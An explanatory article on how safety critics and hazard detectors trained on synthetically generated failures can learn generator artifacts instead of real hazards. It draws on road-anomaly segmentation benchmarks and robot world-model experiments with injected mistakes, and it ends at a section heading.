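# How safety critics trained on synthetic failures can learn the generator instead of the hazard

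## What a safety critic learns from synthetic failures

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates the chance of a future failure, such as a walking robot falling or a self-driving car colliding. It bases the estimate either on the machine's current state or on that state together with an action the machine might take next. Safety critics come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. The agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, and earns reward for doing its task. An ordinary critic estimates the agent's future reward, whereas engineers use a safety critic's estimate to block risky actions or to penalise them during training.

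A safety critic learns from examples of failure. Real failures are rare and damaging, so engineers often make synthetic ones by crashing a simulated car, shoving a simulated robot, or editing a recording of an uneventful drive to include an accident. The process that produces these failures is the generator. The critic is supposed to learn the hazard, meaning the condition in the world that causes the failure. But synthetic failures also contain generator artifacts, which are regularities that come from how the failures were made and that real failures lack. A critic can score very well on its training data by learning an artifact, and then rate a real hazard as harmless because the artifact is missing.

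### The training target

The usual formulation goes back to Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*. Their method first lets an agent practise where failure is tolerable, for instance in a simulator, and then moves it to a harder task with the critic blocking dangerous actions. The designer does not have to specify what leads to failure, only to recognise failure when it happens. An indicator I(s) equals 1 if the state s is a failure and 0 if it is not, and a failure ends the episode. The critic Q(s, a), which scores taking action a in state s, should then satisfy

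Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy takes there, E is the average over both, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. If the agent has already failed, the score is 1. Otherwise, the score is γ times the average score at the next step. The recursion carries the failure label, a single bit recorded when the agent falls, back to the states that led to the fall. The discount weakens this signal at each step back, so the score is a discounted probability of failure, lower for failures further off.

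The critic is a neural network trained to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. A delayed copy of the network supplies the value of the next step, so the critic learns from its own earlier estimates except at failures.

Srinivasan and colleagues' method samples several candidate actions, discards any that the critic scores above a threshold, and falls back on the lowest-scoring one if none remain. In a simulated navigation task with two lava pits, an agent with a threshold of 0.05 went around the pits, while one with a threshold of 0.2 went straight between them. With the critic, a simulated four-legged robot fell about 5% of the time while learning to walk faster, and roughly three times as often without it. The method's safety proof assumes that the critic is accurate and that practice has covered every state and action the agent will meet later. The paper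 leaves out-of-distribution queries, which concern states unlike the training data, to future work. A critic trained only on synthetic failures may face such a query at its first real hazard.

Some recent critics use a simpler label. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) simulate a four-legged robot under random pushes and varied physics. They label each state by whether the robot gets through the next H steps without a failure. The critic learns to classify states by this label, with extra training terms that keep successive scores consistent.

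### Why engineers manufacture failures

A car that drove as safely as a person would have one fatal crash about every hundred million miles on average, according to *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022). A later version of the argument, *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024), says that ordinary driving data often outnumber safety-critical data by more than a million to one, while the standard corrections for unbalanced data usually handle ratios of less than a thousand to one.

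Liu and Feng also work out how rarity affects learning. A network improves by following a gradient, the direction of change in its parameters that most improves its performance, which it estimates by averaging over examples. Suppose the ordinary examples' contributions average to zero, so that only the rare examples determine the gradient, and suppose the size of a contribution does not depend on whether the example is rare. The ordinary data then add only noise. If rare examples make up a fraction 10^(−r) of the data, the variance of the estimate is at least 10^r times what the rare examples alone would give. For one-in-a-million examples, that is a factor of at least a million. They think the second assumption roughly holds at the start of training, so the difficulty arises early.

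*Uncertainty-Guided Label Rebalancing for CPS Safety Monitoring* (2026) warns that a safety monitor can be highly accurate and still fail to detect the critical states. In an extreme case, at the same one-in-a-million rate, a predictor that always answers "safe" is right 99.9999% of the time. Failures also become scarcer as the agent improves. Ju and colleagues encounter this even in a simulator, where failures are harmless. As the policy improves, the robot stops falling, and the critic may lose the ability to recognize a fall. They keep old failures in a separate store and put a fixed share of them into every training batch.

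Near misses help a little. In simulated testing they occur about a thousand times as often as crashes, according to University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026), and they show the critic a dangerous situation from which the car escaped. They still leave a large gap, which engineers fill with four main kinds of generator:

- A simulator computes failures from a hand-built model of the machine and its surroundings. Odinokov and Yavorskiy (2026), in *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety*, propose building a digital copy of a workplace, injecting a fault such as a blocked sensor, and varying the lighting, camera angle and objects thousands of times, with automatic labels.
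- A learned model produces failures from patterns in recorded data; if it predicts the next state from the current state and action it is a world model, and some safety filters, which override dangerous actions at runtime, learn entirely inside one.
- An adversary searches for disturbances, such as pushes, sensor noise or another driver's moves, that make the agent fail.
- An editing procedure alters or blends real records, for instance by pasting an obstacle into a photograph.

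*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) already uses blending in critic training. It takes the recorded states about which the critic is least certain and interpolates between each one and a nearby state that the critic predicts confidently, to fill in thinly covered regions. Synthetic samples may not resemble anything real, and *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), a paper on predicting injuries in automated-driving crashes, observes that few studies check their credibility before training on them.

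### Three routes to the wrong lesson

A safety critic can miss a hazard by giving a low score to a state that is heading for failure, or raise a false alarm by giving a high score to a state that is not. For a rover in a forest, a missed hazard can break the machine, while a false alarm makes it stop. *GAFT* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) therefore grades its hazard detector for such a rover with F2, a measure that weights recall (the share of hazards found) four times as heavily as precision (the share of alarms that are correct).

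False alarms do harm too when the critic also guides learning. Bethell and colleagues compared critics on a simulated driving task. A standard critic underestimated risk at the edges of the hazards, while a critic designed to overestimate risk raised its scores across the whole map. If nearly every action looks unsafe, the policy can't tell which way to improve, and learning stalls.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut feature as one that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data from elsewhere. In its toy example, a network is trained to tell stars from moons on pictures where stars are always at the top right or bottom left and moons are in the other two corners. The network learns the positions, so it does well on new pictures with the same layout but does no better than guessing once the shapes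 move. The paper also describes a pneumonia detector that worked on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token in the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

Synthetic failures allow the same kind of shortcut. If the safe examples are real recordings and the unsafe ones come from a generator, any consistent difference between recorded and generated data separates the classes, whether or not it relates to danger. Srinivasan and colleagues and Ju and colleagues draw both classes from one simulator, which removes the most obvious shortcut, but subtler ones can remain. If a sharp sideways shove precedes every simulated fall, a critic could learn to recognise the shove instead of the loss of balance. Geirhos and colleagues interpret the gap between performance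 in simulation and in reality as adaptation to details of the simulation, and report that varying colours, sizes, textures and lighting narrows it considerably. Collecting more data of the same kind does not narrow it, because the larger set still contains the shortcut.

Training on real failures does not guarantee that a model avoids shortcuts. Xu and colleagues drove their rover until an obstacle trapped it and a person had to free it. This happened 40 times and yielded 124 images. Some of the obstacles were long pale logs and the rest were short dark stumps. They fine-tuned an image model on one obstacle type in four different ways. The resulting models had F2 scores between 0.86 and 0.99 on their training images, but between 0.004 and 0.028 on the other obstacle type, below the 0.042 expected from random guessing. Xu and colleagues note that these results fit reliance on scenario-specific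 cues but don't show which cues the models used. The benchmark has only two obstacle types and tests a detector of hazards in single images rather than a safety critic, but it shows that a model can score high on familiar failures and still do worse than chance on unfamiliar ones.

Shortcuts mostly cause the critic to miss real hazards, because those hazards lack the generator's artifacts. They can also cause false alarms when a harmless real state resembles an artifact.

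Some synthetic failures exist only in the simulator or world model. A simulated foot may catch on a seam between two floor tiles that a real foot would slide over, or a world model may predict that a stable stack of blocks will topple. A critic trained on these failures will misjudge such cases even if it learns no shortcuts, because its training data are wrong. Deliberately searching for failures makes this worse, because a search rewarded for every failure will collect the simulator's mistakes along with the agent's. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, raises the related concern that generators steered toward dangerous scenes optimise a proxy for danger and can produce scenes that would never occur on a real road.

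The labels can misrepresent the hazard even if the physics is right. In Odinokov and Yavorskiy's illustration, a robot sets cans on a kindergarten table, and the pipeline marks a placement as a violation whenever the can is less than 10 cm from the edge, even if it doesn't fall. A model trained on those labels learns the 10 cm rule, which may be good policy but doesn't estimate the chance that a child gets hurt.

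Invented failures lead to false alarms around safe states. The same faulty simulator can also leave out failures that do happen, which leads to missed hazards. Liu and Feng make the more general point that inaccuracy in simulated driving can make a vehicle look safer or less safe than it is.

A simulator will accept almost any number for the strength of a push, so a generator can train the critic on shoves that a real robot would almost never meet or could not survive. The physics of the resulting fall may be entirely correct, but the critic sees it far too often. Suppose a robot is standing still and the generator delivers an unsurvivable shove on one time step in a hundred. With a discount of 0.9, the recursive target gives standing still a score Q that satisfies Q = 0.9 × (0.01 + 0.99 × Q), so Q is about 0.08. That is above the cautious threshold of 0.05 that Srinivasan and colleagues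 tried. If the real robot meets such a shove once in a million steps, almost all of that score is false alarm.

Failures that no policy could avoid also carry no information about what to do. Every action in the example gets the same score of 0.08, so a filter with that threshold blocks all of them and falls back on the action with the lowest score, even though any difference between the scores is estimation error. Some researchers therefore insist on feasible scenarios, in which at least one available policy could avoid the failure.

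### A mark that outweighs the hazard

A trace of the generator can predict the safety label better than a sign of the hazard does, as an invented example shows. Suppose the training data are half real safe states and half synthetic unsafe states. The generator leaves a faint blur in 98% of the unsafe states, and 1% of the safe states have a similar blur. A foot starting to slip, which is a real sign of the hazard, appears in 90% of the unsafe states and 10% of the safe ones. A classifier that uses only the blur is right 98.5% of the time, compared with 90% for one that uses only the slipping foot.

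The classifier now receives both the mark and the cue, which we assume are independent within each class. The table shows how often each combination occurs and the failure probability that the best possible classifier for the training data assigns to it.

| The state shows | Share of unsafe states | Share of safe states | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark and cue | 88.2% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
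| Mark only | 9.8% | 0.9% | 91.6% |
| Cue only | 1.8% | 9.9% | 15.4% |
| Neither | 0.2% | 89.1% | 0.2% |

A real hazard belongs in the "cue only" row, because the foot is slipping but the image has no blur, since no generator made it. In log-odds, where evidence adds up and zero means an even chance, the cue contributes ln(0.90/0.10), about 2.20, and the absence of blur contributes ln(0.02/0.99), about −3.90. The total is −1.70, which is a failure probability of about 15%. At the ordinary cut-off of one half, the classifier rates the hazard as safe. This matches the training data, in which a slipping foot without blur was safe more than five times out of six.

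In the table, the best classifier labels both marked rows unsafe and both unmarked rows safe, whatever the foot cue shows. It is therefore right 98.5% of the time, as often as a classifier that ignores the cue, and it would score 98.5% again on a held-out test set from the same source. But if real hazards carried the mark as rarely as real safe states do, it would catch only 1% of them. A classifier that uses only the cue scores lower in the table, at 90%, but would catch nine in ten of those real hazards.

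Safety critics use cut-offs much lower than one half, and in this example a threshold of 0.05 is low enough for the 15% state to set off the alarm. This works only if the critic has learned the cue. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the most common loss function for classifiers encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. A network that learned only the mark would give every unmarked state the same score, about 2%, and no threshold could then separate a slipping foot from a steady one.

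A better fix is to break the link between the mark and the label by including real failures, which carry no mark. If these showed the cue as often as the synthetic failures do and made up just over 9% of the unsafe half, the probability of failure given an unmarked slipping foot would exceed one half. That share is modest, but real failures are the hardest data to get.

### How one false label spreads

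The table treats each state separately, as a classifier does. A critic with the recursive target also spreads errors to earlier states. Suppose a simulator wrongly ends an episode in failure, and each of the three states before it always leads to the next. The false failure has a score of 1. With a discount of 0.9, the three earlier states get targets of 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, counting back from the failure. None of them is dangerous in the real system, and the simulator got only the final label wrong.

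The discount limits how far back the chain extends. A filter with a threshold of 0.2 would block the actions along this path up to 15 steps before the false failure, and one with a threshold of 0.05 would block them up to 28 steps before. Branching weakens the effect. If each state leads to the next only half the time and to a safe state otherwise, the targets fall to 0.45, 0.20 and 0.09. A false failure therefore does the most damage where the generator reaches it reliably, as happens when an adversary has found a fault in the simulator and keeps returning to it.

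With the horizon labels of Ju and colleagues, a false failure can mislabel only the states within H steps of it. But every state in that window receives the full "unsafe" label, and training only reduces the weight of those farther from the failure.

The recursion also passes missed hazards back to earlier states. In some systems a learned classifier, rather than a sensor or a person, decides which states count as failures. If that classifier gives a real failure the 15% from the table, the recursion sets the preceding state's target to about 0.14 instead of 0.9, so the critic is trained to underestimate the danger of that state.

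## Road-hazard detectors and objects pasted into photographs

Generator artifacts are easiest to see in a photograph with something pasted into it. The camera system of a self-driving car often includes a semantic segmentation network, which assigns each pixel one class, such as road, car or person, from a fixed list. Cityscapes, a standard collection of street photographs from European cities, has 19 such classes. A sofa in the road fits none of them, but the network still assigns its pixels to known classes, often with high confidence. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that labels a tiger as a person. Anomaly segmentation is the task of marking the pixels that belong to unfamiliar objects. A detector gives each pixel a score, which should be high where the image shows something outside the known classes.

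These detectors are perception models, not safety critics. They judge one image at a time and estimate how unfamiliar an object is rather than how likely a future failure is, so even an aeroplane in the sky counts as an anomaly. But their developers also lack real examples, make up for it by editing photographs, and can then test the detector on real objects. A critic that reads camera images and trains on edited ones could learn the same editing marks, though this is an inference from the detectors, and their developers did not measure it.

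### How Fishyscapes pastes an object

Blum and colleagues built Fishyscapes as a public test of anomaly segmentation. One part of it, Fishyscapes Static, consists of Cityscapes photographs with objects pasted in from Pascal VOC, a general image collection. Pascal VOC includes each object's outline, so a program can cut the object out. Blum and colleagues use 12 classes that do not occur in Cityscapes, including cows, sofas and boats, and drop any object that is too small to see or runs off the edge of its original photograph. The program picks each object's size and position at random, but keeps objects off the car carrying the camera and favours the lower half of the image for mammals and the upper half for birds and aeroplanes.

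Blum and colleagues then process the object to look more like part of a Cityscapes image. They modelled the steps on earlier work on augmented driving scenes, but left out those that need a 3D model of the object, such as adapting shadows and lighting, so a dog photographed indoors keeps its indoor light. They also add synthetic fog to the original pixels of some images to prevent cheating by comparison with the published Cityscapes versions. If the fog covers only those pixels, as they describe, the pasted object stays clear while the street around it is hazy.

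A second part, Fishyscapes Web, uses objects from recent internet images and changes every three months. Its more elaborate blending softens the object's outline, shifts the object's brightness and colours towards those of the street, and adds colour noise.

Blum and colleagues recognised that a method might detect the editing instead of the anomaly. To expose such methods, they included real images from Lost and Found, an earlier dataset of small road hazards photographed around Stuttgart with the same camera set-up as Cityscapes. They removed scenes in which the hazard was a child or a bicycle, because Cityscapes contains both, and labelled the rest pixel by pixel.

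### The marks that pasting leaves

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, name edge effects, mismatched orientation and lighting as cues that reveal a pasted object and make the detection task trivial. On a Fishyscapes image, they drew arrows showing the direction of the light, estimated by eye, and the arrows on the pasted object don't match those on the street. They say existing techniques for detecting doctored photographs are good at finding such inconsistencies. This shows that the cue exists, but a road-hazard detector might not use it.

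Pasted objects can also be the wrong size or in the wrong place. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer et al., 2023) describes WD-Pascal, a small dataset in which the pasted animals vary in size and are sometimes missing part of the body.

Hendrycks and colleagues' own remedy is StreetHazards, a dataset they made in the driving simulator CARLA. They put a 3D model of the object into the simulated street and render the whole scene again, so the object gets the right lighting and orientation. Because the background is rendered too, a computer-generated look no longer separates the object from its surroundings, though it still separates the whole dataset from real photographs. Bogdoll and colleagues also point out that most of the 250 inserted objects are in places that do not matter for driving.

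In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) reject synthetic anomalies as neither realistic nor representative of what happens on roads. Blum, who had co-written Fishyscapes, was a co-author. The benchmark contains only real photographs. RoadAnomaly21 has 100 web images with 26 kinds of anomaly, and RoadObstacle21 has 327 images of objects on the road ahead, such as stuffed toys and tree stumps.

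### Scores on pasted and real objects

Fishyscapes contains both kinds of object, so it allows a direct comparison. Its main measure is average precision (AP), the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, averaged over the possible alarm thresholds. Random guessing gives an AP equal to the share of anomalous pixels in the data. The second measure, the false alarm rate, is the share of ordinary pixels that a detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous ones. The table gives results from Blum and colleagues, in percent.

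| Method | AP, pasted objects | AP, real objects | False alarm rate, pasted | False alarm rate, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 2.5 | 0.3 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Softmax confidence | 12.9 | 1.8 | 39.8 | 44.8 |
| Void classifier | 45.0 | 10.3 | 19.4 | 22.1 |
| Bayesian DeepLab | 48.7 | 9.8 | 15.5 | 38.5 |
| Embedding density | 62.1 | 4.3 | 17.4 | 47.2 |
| Dirichlet DeepLab | 31.3 | 34.3 | 84.6 | 47.4 |

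Softmax confidence flags pixels where the segmentation network gives its predicted class a low probability. The void classifier adds a class trained on the parts of Cityscapes images that fit none of the usual classes. Bayesian DeepLab runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs differ. The embedding density method models the network's internal features on ordinary images and flags unlikely features. This method has the best AP on pasted objects but one of the worst on real ones.

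These methods may not have been detecting the pasting, because the two test sets also differ in other ways, most of all in the size of the objects. Fishyscapes Static has about 44,000 pasted pixels per image, the area of a square 210 pixels on a side. The average real object in the Lost and Found validation images fills 0.13% of the picture, according to Chan and colleagues, which is the area of a square about 52 pixels on a side.

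Size affects AP even when the detector works equally well on both sets. Take the void classifier at the threshold in the table, where it catches 95% of anomalous pixels and wrongly flags 19.4% of ordinary ones. If anomalies fill 2.5% of the images, its precision is

0.95 × 0.025 / (0.95 × 0.025 + 0.194 × 0.975) ≈ 11%

If they fill 0.3%, the same formula gives 1.5% for the same detector, because there are far more ordinary pixels for each anomalous one.

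The false alarm rate does not depend on this ratio. By that measure, the void classifier does only slightly worse on real objects, although its AP falls by more than three quarters. Bayesian DeepLab and the embedding density method raise more than twice as many false alarms on real objects as on pasted ones, but paste marks need not be the cause. Blum and colleagues attribute the gap to the small objects, which give a network less information, and to the unfamiliar streets, where they saw many false alarms. Cityscapes shows city streets, while Lost and Found shows housing areas, industrial areas and large parking lots. Dirichlet DeepLab, which is trained to be uncertain on the unclassified parts of Cityscapes, has a slightly higher AP and a much lower false alarm rate on real objects, so the move to real photographs does not hurt every method.

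None of the methods in the table trained on pasted objects, so they cannot have learned in training that pasting means danger. At most, they flagged the pasted region because it differed from the ordinary photographs they had trained on, and the test counted that as a correct detection. Most of the leading detectors since then do train on pasted objects, according to *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025). The objects usually come from COCO, another general image collection, and the backgrounds from Cityscapes.

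The later detectors show a large gap too. In the benchmark results that Xia and colleagues compile, Mask2Anomaly has an AP of 95.2 on the pasted objects of Fishyscapes Static and 46.0 on the real ones of Lost and Found. PEBAL has 92.4 and 44.2. Learning to recognise pasting would produce such a gap, but Mask2Anomaly also reaches 93.3 on RoadObstacle21, where the objects are real and, at 0.10% of the image on average, just as small, so it must have learned something about real obstacles. PEBAL gets only 5.0 there. RoadObstacle21 is easier in one respect, because it scores only the road surface and ignores false alarms on buildings or trees, so it does not settle how much of the Lost and Found gap comes from pasting.

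### Changing only the paste

A cleaner experiment would paste familiar objects by the same procedure, for example by cutting a car out of one Cityscapes image, pasting it into another and labeling it as normal. If a detector flags the car, it is reacting to the pasting. Fishyscapes cannot provide this control because it pastes only objects of unfamiliar classes, so every pasted object is also an anomaly.

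One detector in Xia and colleagues' comparison is trained in a way that comes close to this control. It extends a detector called RPL by adding ordinary objects from COCO to the training data. The pasted anomalies also come from COCO, so this should weaken any link between coming from COCO and being anomalous. The extended version's AP on the real Lost and Found validation images is 70.6, against 66.7 for plain RPL, but the gain could come from an additional network module that plain RPL lacks.

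The other approach is to vary the blending, which Blum and colleagues did, partly by accident, between the March and June 2019 editions of Fishyscapes Web. For June they changed the colour adjustment and added motion blur, distance blur and a glow that imitates overexposure. The AP of the embedding density method fell from 78.9 to 41.9. A simpler method, which compares a pixel's features with their nearest neighbours in the training images, fell from 50.4 to 36.5. Object size cannot explain these drops, because the score for random guessing hardly moved (2.6 in March and 2.8 in June). The June edition also used new objects, but they were not harder for every method, since Bayesian DeepLab and the void classifier both improved by a few points. Blum and colleagues take the drop as a sign that methods based on internal features are sensitive to visual appearance. The better blending is the most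 likely cause, though blur also makes any object harder to see, whether or not it was pasted in.

The best evidence that a network can learn paste marks in training comes from *DeePaste* (Kassel and Werman, 2021). Kassel and Werman trained a network to find 11 grocery products, such as a cola can or a box of rice, in photographs of kitchen scenes. They cut the products out of one collection, pasted them onto backgrounds from another, and made several training sets of about 6,000 images that differed in how they treated the border between object and background. They tested each network on the same real photographs. The scores are again average precision, but here for finding whole objects, averaged over the products.

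| Treatment of the border in training | Score on real photographs |
|---|---|
| No blending | 65.2 |
| Gaussian blurring | 69.8 |
| Poisson blending | 59.2 |
| Inpainted border | 73.7 |
| Same scenes repeated with different blends | 73.9 |
| Same, with inpainting among the blends | 77.8 |

Kassel and Werman inpaint the border by erasing a thin strip around the object and filling it in with a second network, which they trained on images of the same kind. This step alone improves results by 8.5 points over plain pasting. The products, backgrounds and test photographs come from the same sources throughout, so the inpainting is the obvious explanation for the gain. Kassel and Werman argue that plain pasting trains the network to rely on the border instead of the product.

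The repeated scenes support this reading. Each scene appears several times with the same products in the same places, and only the blending changes, so no single kind of border is a reliable sign of a product. With these repeated scenes, the network does better on real photographs even without the inpainting. The idea comes from earlier work by Dwibedi and colleagues, who reported the same effect.

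Poisson blending, a standard photo-editing technique that merges the object's colours into the background, did worse than no blending. Kassel and Werman observe that it often hides large parts of the object. The effect of blending also varied by product. Simple blurring raised the score for a tin of Pringles from 44.4 to 66.4 but slightly lowered the score for Coffee Mate. Finding a known product in a kitchen is a different task from noticing an unknown object on a road, so the size of the effect may not be the same on roads.

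### More realistic anomalies

Xia and colleagues applied similar ideas to roads. They suspect that detectors trained on crudely pasted objects attend to the mismatch between object and background. In their generator, Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, produces an object from a prompt such as "one dog in the wild". A second network cuts the object out. The harmonisation blender then searches the street image for a good position and adjusts the object's size and lighting to match.

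To measure the generator's contribution, Xia and colleagues trained RPL once with the old pasting method and once with the new generator, using 44,500 objects each time. AP rose from 66.7 to 71.0 on Lost and Found, and from 59.4 to 63.9 on ComsAmy, their own set of 468 real photographs, nearly half of them taken in bad weather. On RoadAnomaly, a third set of real photographs, AP stayed at 67.7. They report an overall gain of 6.1 points, but the gains on these three sets average 2.9.

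The experiment does not show how much of this came from blending, because the new generator also changes the objects, taking 25,051 from Stable Diffusion and the rest from COCO. It could also introduce a new shortcut, since a detector can learn diffusion-made textures if they appear only in the anomalies. The COCO objects make that shortcut less reliable but do not rule it out.

Xia and colleagues' complete method, which adds a new anomaly score and a new training loss, reaches 71.4 on the Lost and Found test images and 96.5 on Fishyscapes Static. The gap is 25 points, compared with 41 for the extended RPL, the strongest earlier detector on Lost and Found in their comparison. Some of that reduction must come from the new score and loss.

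*ClimaOoD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) generates the street as well as the object. The system takes a map of where the road, buildings and other classes should be and produces a matching scene in the chosen weather. It then picks a spot on the drivable surface, sets the object's size according to its distance, and uses a diffusion model to paint it in. The researchers made 10,230 training images with 93 kinds of anomaly. They also made a test set with the same generator, but a detector that had learned the generator's marks could do well on it, so the real photographs are a better test.

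Liu and colleagues retrained four detectors and tested each on four sets of real photographs. AP rose in 14 of the 16 comparisons, and the average change across all 16 was a gain of 2.9 points. On Lost and Found, the gains ranged from 3.1 to 5.6 points. AP fell by about half a point in each of the other two comparisons, where the detectors had already scored above 95. RPL's AP rose 5.3 points on Lost and Found, but its false alarm rate there also rose, from 2.5% to 2.8%.

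These gains combine the effects of realism and variety, because the new images also show more weather, places and kinds of object. Liu and colleagues partly separated the two by training on three sets of equal size: the older synthetic images, their own images of city streets in clear weather, and their own images of every kind. On RoadAnomaly21, switching from the first set to the second raised AP from 88.5 to 89.8 for RPL and from 89.4 to 90.2 for another detector, RbA. Adding the other places and weather raised AP by another 1.3 points for RPL and 1.1 for RbA. On the small objects of RoadObstacle21, the clear-weather city images made almost no difference, as RPL gained 0.2 points and RbA lost 0.1.

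## Robot failure detectors trained on injected mistakes

Engineers can create training data for a robot failure detector by adding mistakes to successful demonstrations. For example, they take a recording of an arm placing a cup on a tray and replay its commands, in a simulator or on a real arm, with a weak grip, an early release or a slip injected partway through. They then add the new recording to the training set as a failure. It has no cut edges like those around a road hazard pasted into an image, but it does contain the injected movement. A model trained on many such recordings could learn to recognise that movement without learning whether the cup reached the tray. It would then raise a false alarm when an arm wobbles but still succeeds, and miss a failure that follows a smooth, ordinary-looking motion.

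Most models trained this way are not safety critics but failure detectors, which judge whether a task has failed or is failing now.

### How the mistakes get in

*AHA* (Duan, Pumacay and colleagues, 2025) is a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text. It is trained on failures that a program called FailGen creates by perturbing successful demonstrations in a robot simulator. Six of FailGen's seven kinds of failure are control errors, such as an incomplete grasp or a wrong rotation, and in the seventh the arm handles the wrong object. *FailSafe* (2025) creates failures by shifting, rotating or temporarily freezing the arm. *LabRobFail* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark set in a simulated chemistry laboratory, creates them by adding noise to the planned poses, changing physical properties such as friction and viscosity, and swapping steps or reagents.

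An injected mistake does not always ruin the task. A robot may still deliver a cup it holds too loosely, so a generator that labels every perturbed run a failure gets some labels wrong. *FailSafe* records a case only if the task ultimately fails. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which trains a model to score a robot's progress, lets a deviation end either in failure or in a recovery that rejoins the expert's path. If the data contain only perturbed failures and undisturbed successes, every label is correct, but the perturbation still predicts failure perfectly. Adding recoveries removes this perfect correlation because some perturbed runs then succeed.

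### What pairs and checked outcomes rule out

Some generators produce matched pairs, in which a success and a failure start from the same situation. Wang and colleagues do this so that a detector cannot infer the label from the scene alone. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this helps. If each situation in the data comes with only one action, a predictor that looks only at the situation can fit the data as well as one that also considers the action.

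A matched pair takes that option away. A predictor that sees only the situation must give both runs the same score. If that score is u in log-odds, its loss on the pair under the usual logarithmic penalty is

ln(1 + e^(−u)) + ln(1 + e^u)

This loss is smallest at u = 0, where the predictor gives both runs an even chance and the loss is 2 ln 2, about 1.39. A predictor that also uses the action can separate the runs. If its scores for the two differ by Δ in the right direction, the loss can fall to 2 ln(1 + e^(−Δ/2)), which is about 0.10 for Δ = 6. The calculation shows that using the action can lower the loss on these data, but it does not prove that a trained network will use it. Xu and colleagues also point out that real world models train on more complicated objectives.

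Pairing can also make the injection easier to detect. If each pair consists of an undisturbed success and a perturbed failure, the perturbation is the only difference, and a model can fit every label by detecting it. The data therefore also need perturbed runs that succeeded. Finding them requires executing every perturbed run to the end and labeling it by its outcome.

### An experiment that keeps the survivors

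Xu and colleagues built data with injected mistakes to repair robot world models. One of these models, Cosmos Policy, predicts future images and gives each action a value that is high when the action should lead to success soon. This value is close to a safety critic's score with the sign reversed, although the failures are spoiled tasks, not accidents.

At first, the model assigned nearly the same values to failing and successful actions. On LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated manipulation tasks, the released version of Cosmos Policy gave failing actions an average value of 0.601 and successful actions from the same starting points an average of 0.603. It gave 79% of the actions known to fail a value above 0.5, a share called value optimism.

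The repair method, CureWM, perturbs successful demonstrations in six ways: overshooting the approach, slipping while carrying, oscillating on contact, gripping too weakly, releasing too early and tilting the wrist. Each perturbation comes in several strengths and leaves the earlier actions unchanged. The simulator then runs the altered sequence and records the outcome. Of the 822 replays used in training, 242 failed and 580 succeeded. Xu and colleagues added the replays to the 2,000 records of the official training data and trained the model further with its original objective. Failed replays got a target value of zero, while successful ones kept the usual discounted reward.

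They tested the resulting model on 484 failed and 1,196 successful replays made from other demonstrations of the same ten tasks. When they compared a failing action with a successful one, they showed the model the same image for both, taken just before the actions diverge, so nothing in the image could reveal which action failed.

Value optimism fell to 30%, against 80% for a model trained equally long on the official data alone. Three other CureWM models scored between 38% and 43%. A model can also score low by giving everything a low value, so Xu and colleagues also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failure. AUROC rose from 0.495, about the 0.5 expected from guessing, to 0.743. At the cut-off of 0.5, however, the model classified 38% of successful replays as failures, up from 31%.

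Results on another set of tasks, LIBERO-10, show why both measures are needed. The released model had a value optimism of only 2.5% there, but it judged 99.7% of the successful replays to be failures.

### The same perturbation with different outcomes

An AUROC of 0.743 over all the replays does not by itself show that the model learned about outcomes. A model that recognised only the type and strength of the perturbation would also beat chance, because strong perturbations lead to failure more often than weak ones, and early releases more often than slips.

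To rule this out, Xu and colleagues compared successes and failures only within groups that had the same perturbation type and strength. A model that had learned only to recognise the perturbation would have an AUROC of 0.5 within such a group. Across the 21 groups with at least three successes and three failures, the mean AUROC was 0.537 for the released model and 0.714 for CureWM, so recognising the perturbation cannot explain the whole gain. The table gives the results at full strength, where each group has 56 replays.

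| Perturbation | Failed | Succeeded | AUROC, released model | AUROC, CureWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach overshoot | 8 | 48 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Carry slip | 5 | 51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Contact oscillation | 30 | 26 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Weak grip | 40 | 16 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Early release | 40 | 16 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| Wrist tilt | 35 | 21 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

The improvement is limited to three perturbations. The groups are also small. With 16 successes, ranking one differently can move the score by up to 0.06. The jumps for weak grip and early release are far larger than that, but the changes in the first three rows are too small to be meaningful.

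The test doesn't rule out another explanation. CureWM trained on the same ten tasks, so it could have learned which of them can be done with a weak grip, and that might not help on other tasks. The number of weak-grip failures barely depends on the strength of the perturbation, at 40, 41 and 40 out of 56 for the three highest strengths. This suggests that much the same demonstrations fail each time, perhaps because only some tasks need a firm grip. Some of the learning does carry over to other tasks, but much less than the table suggests. On two other sets of LIBERO tasks, for which the model saw no perturbed replays, AUROC rose from 0.522 to 0.629 and from 0.466 to 0.587. On LIBERO-10 it stayed at chance.

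With wrist tilts, the model got better at ranking successful attempts above failed ones, but it also judged 68% of the successful ones to be failures, up from 35%. It seems to have learned some of what makes a particular tilt cause a failure, but also to treat the injected tilt itself as a bad sign.

### Leaving one perturbation out
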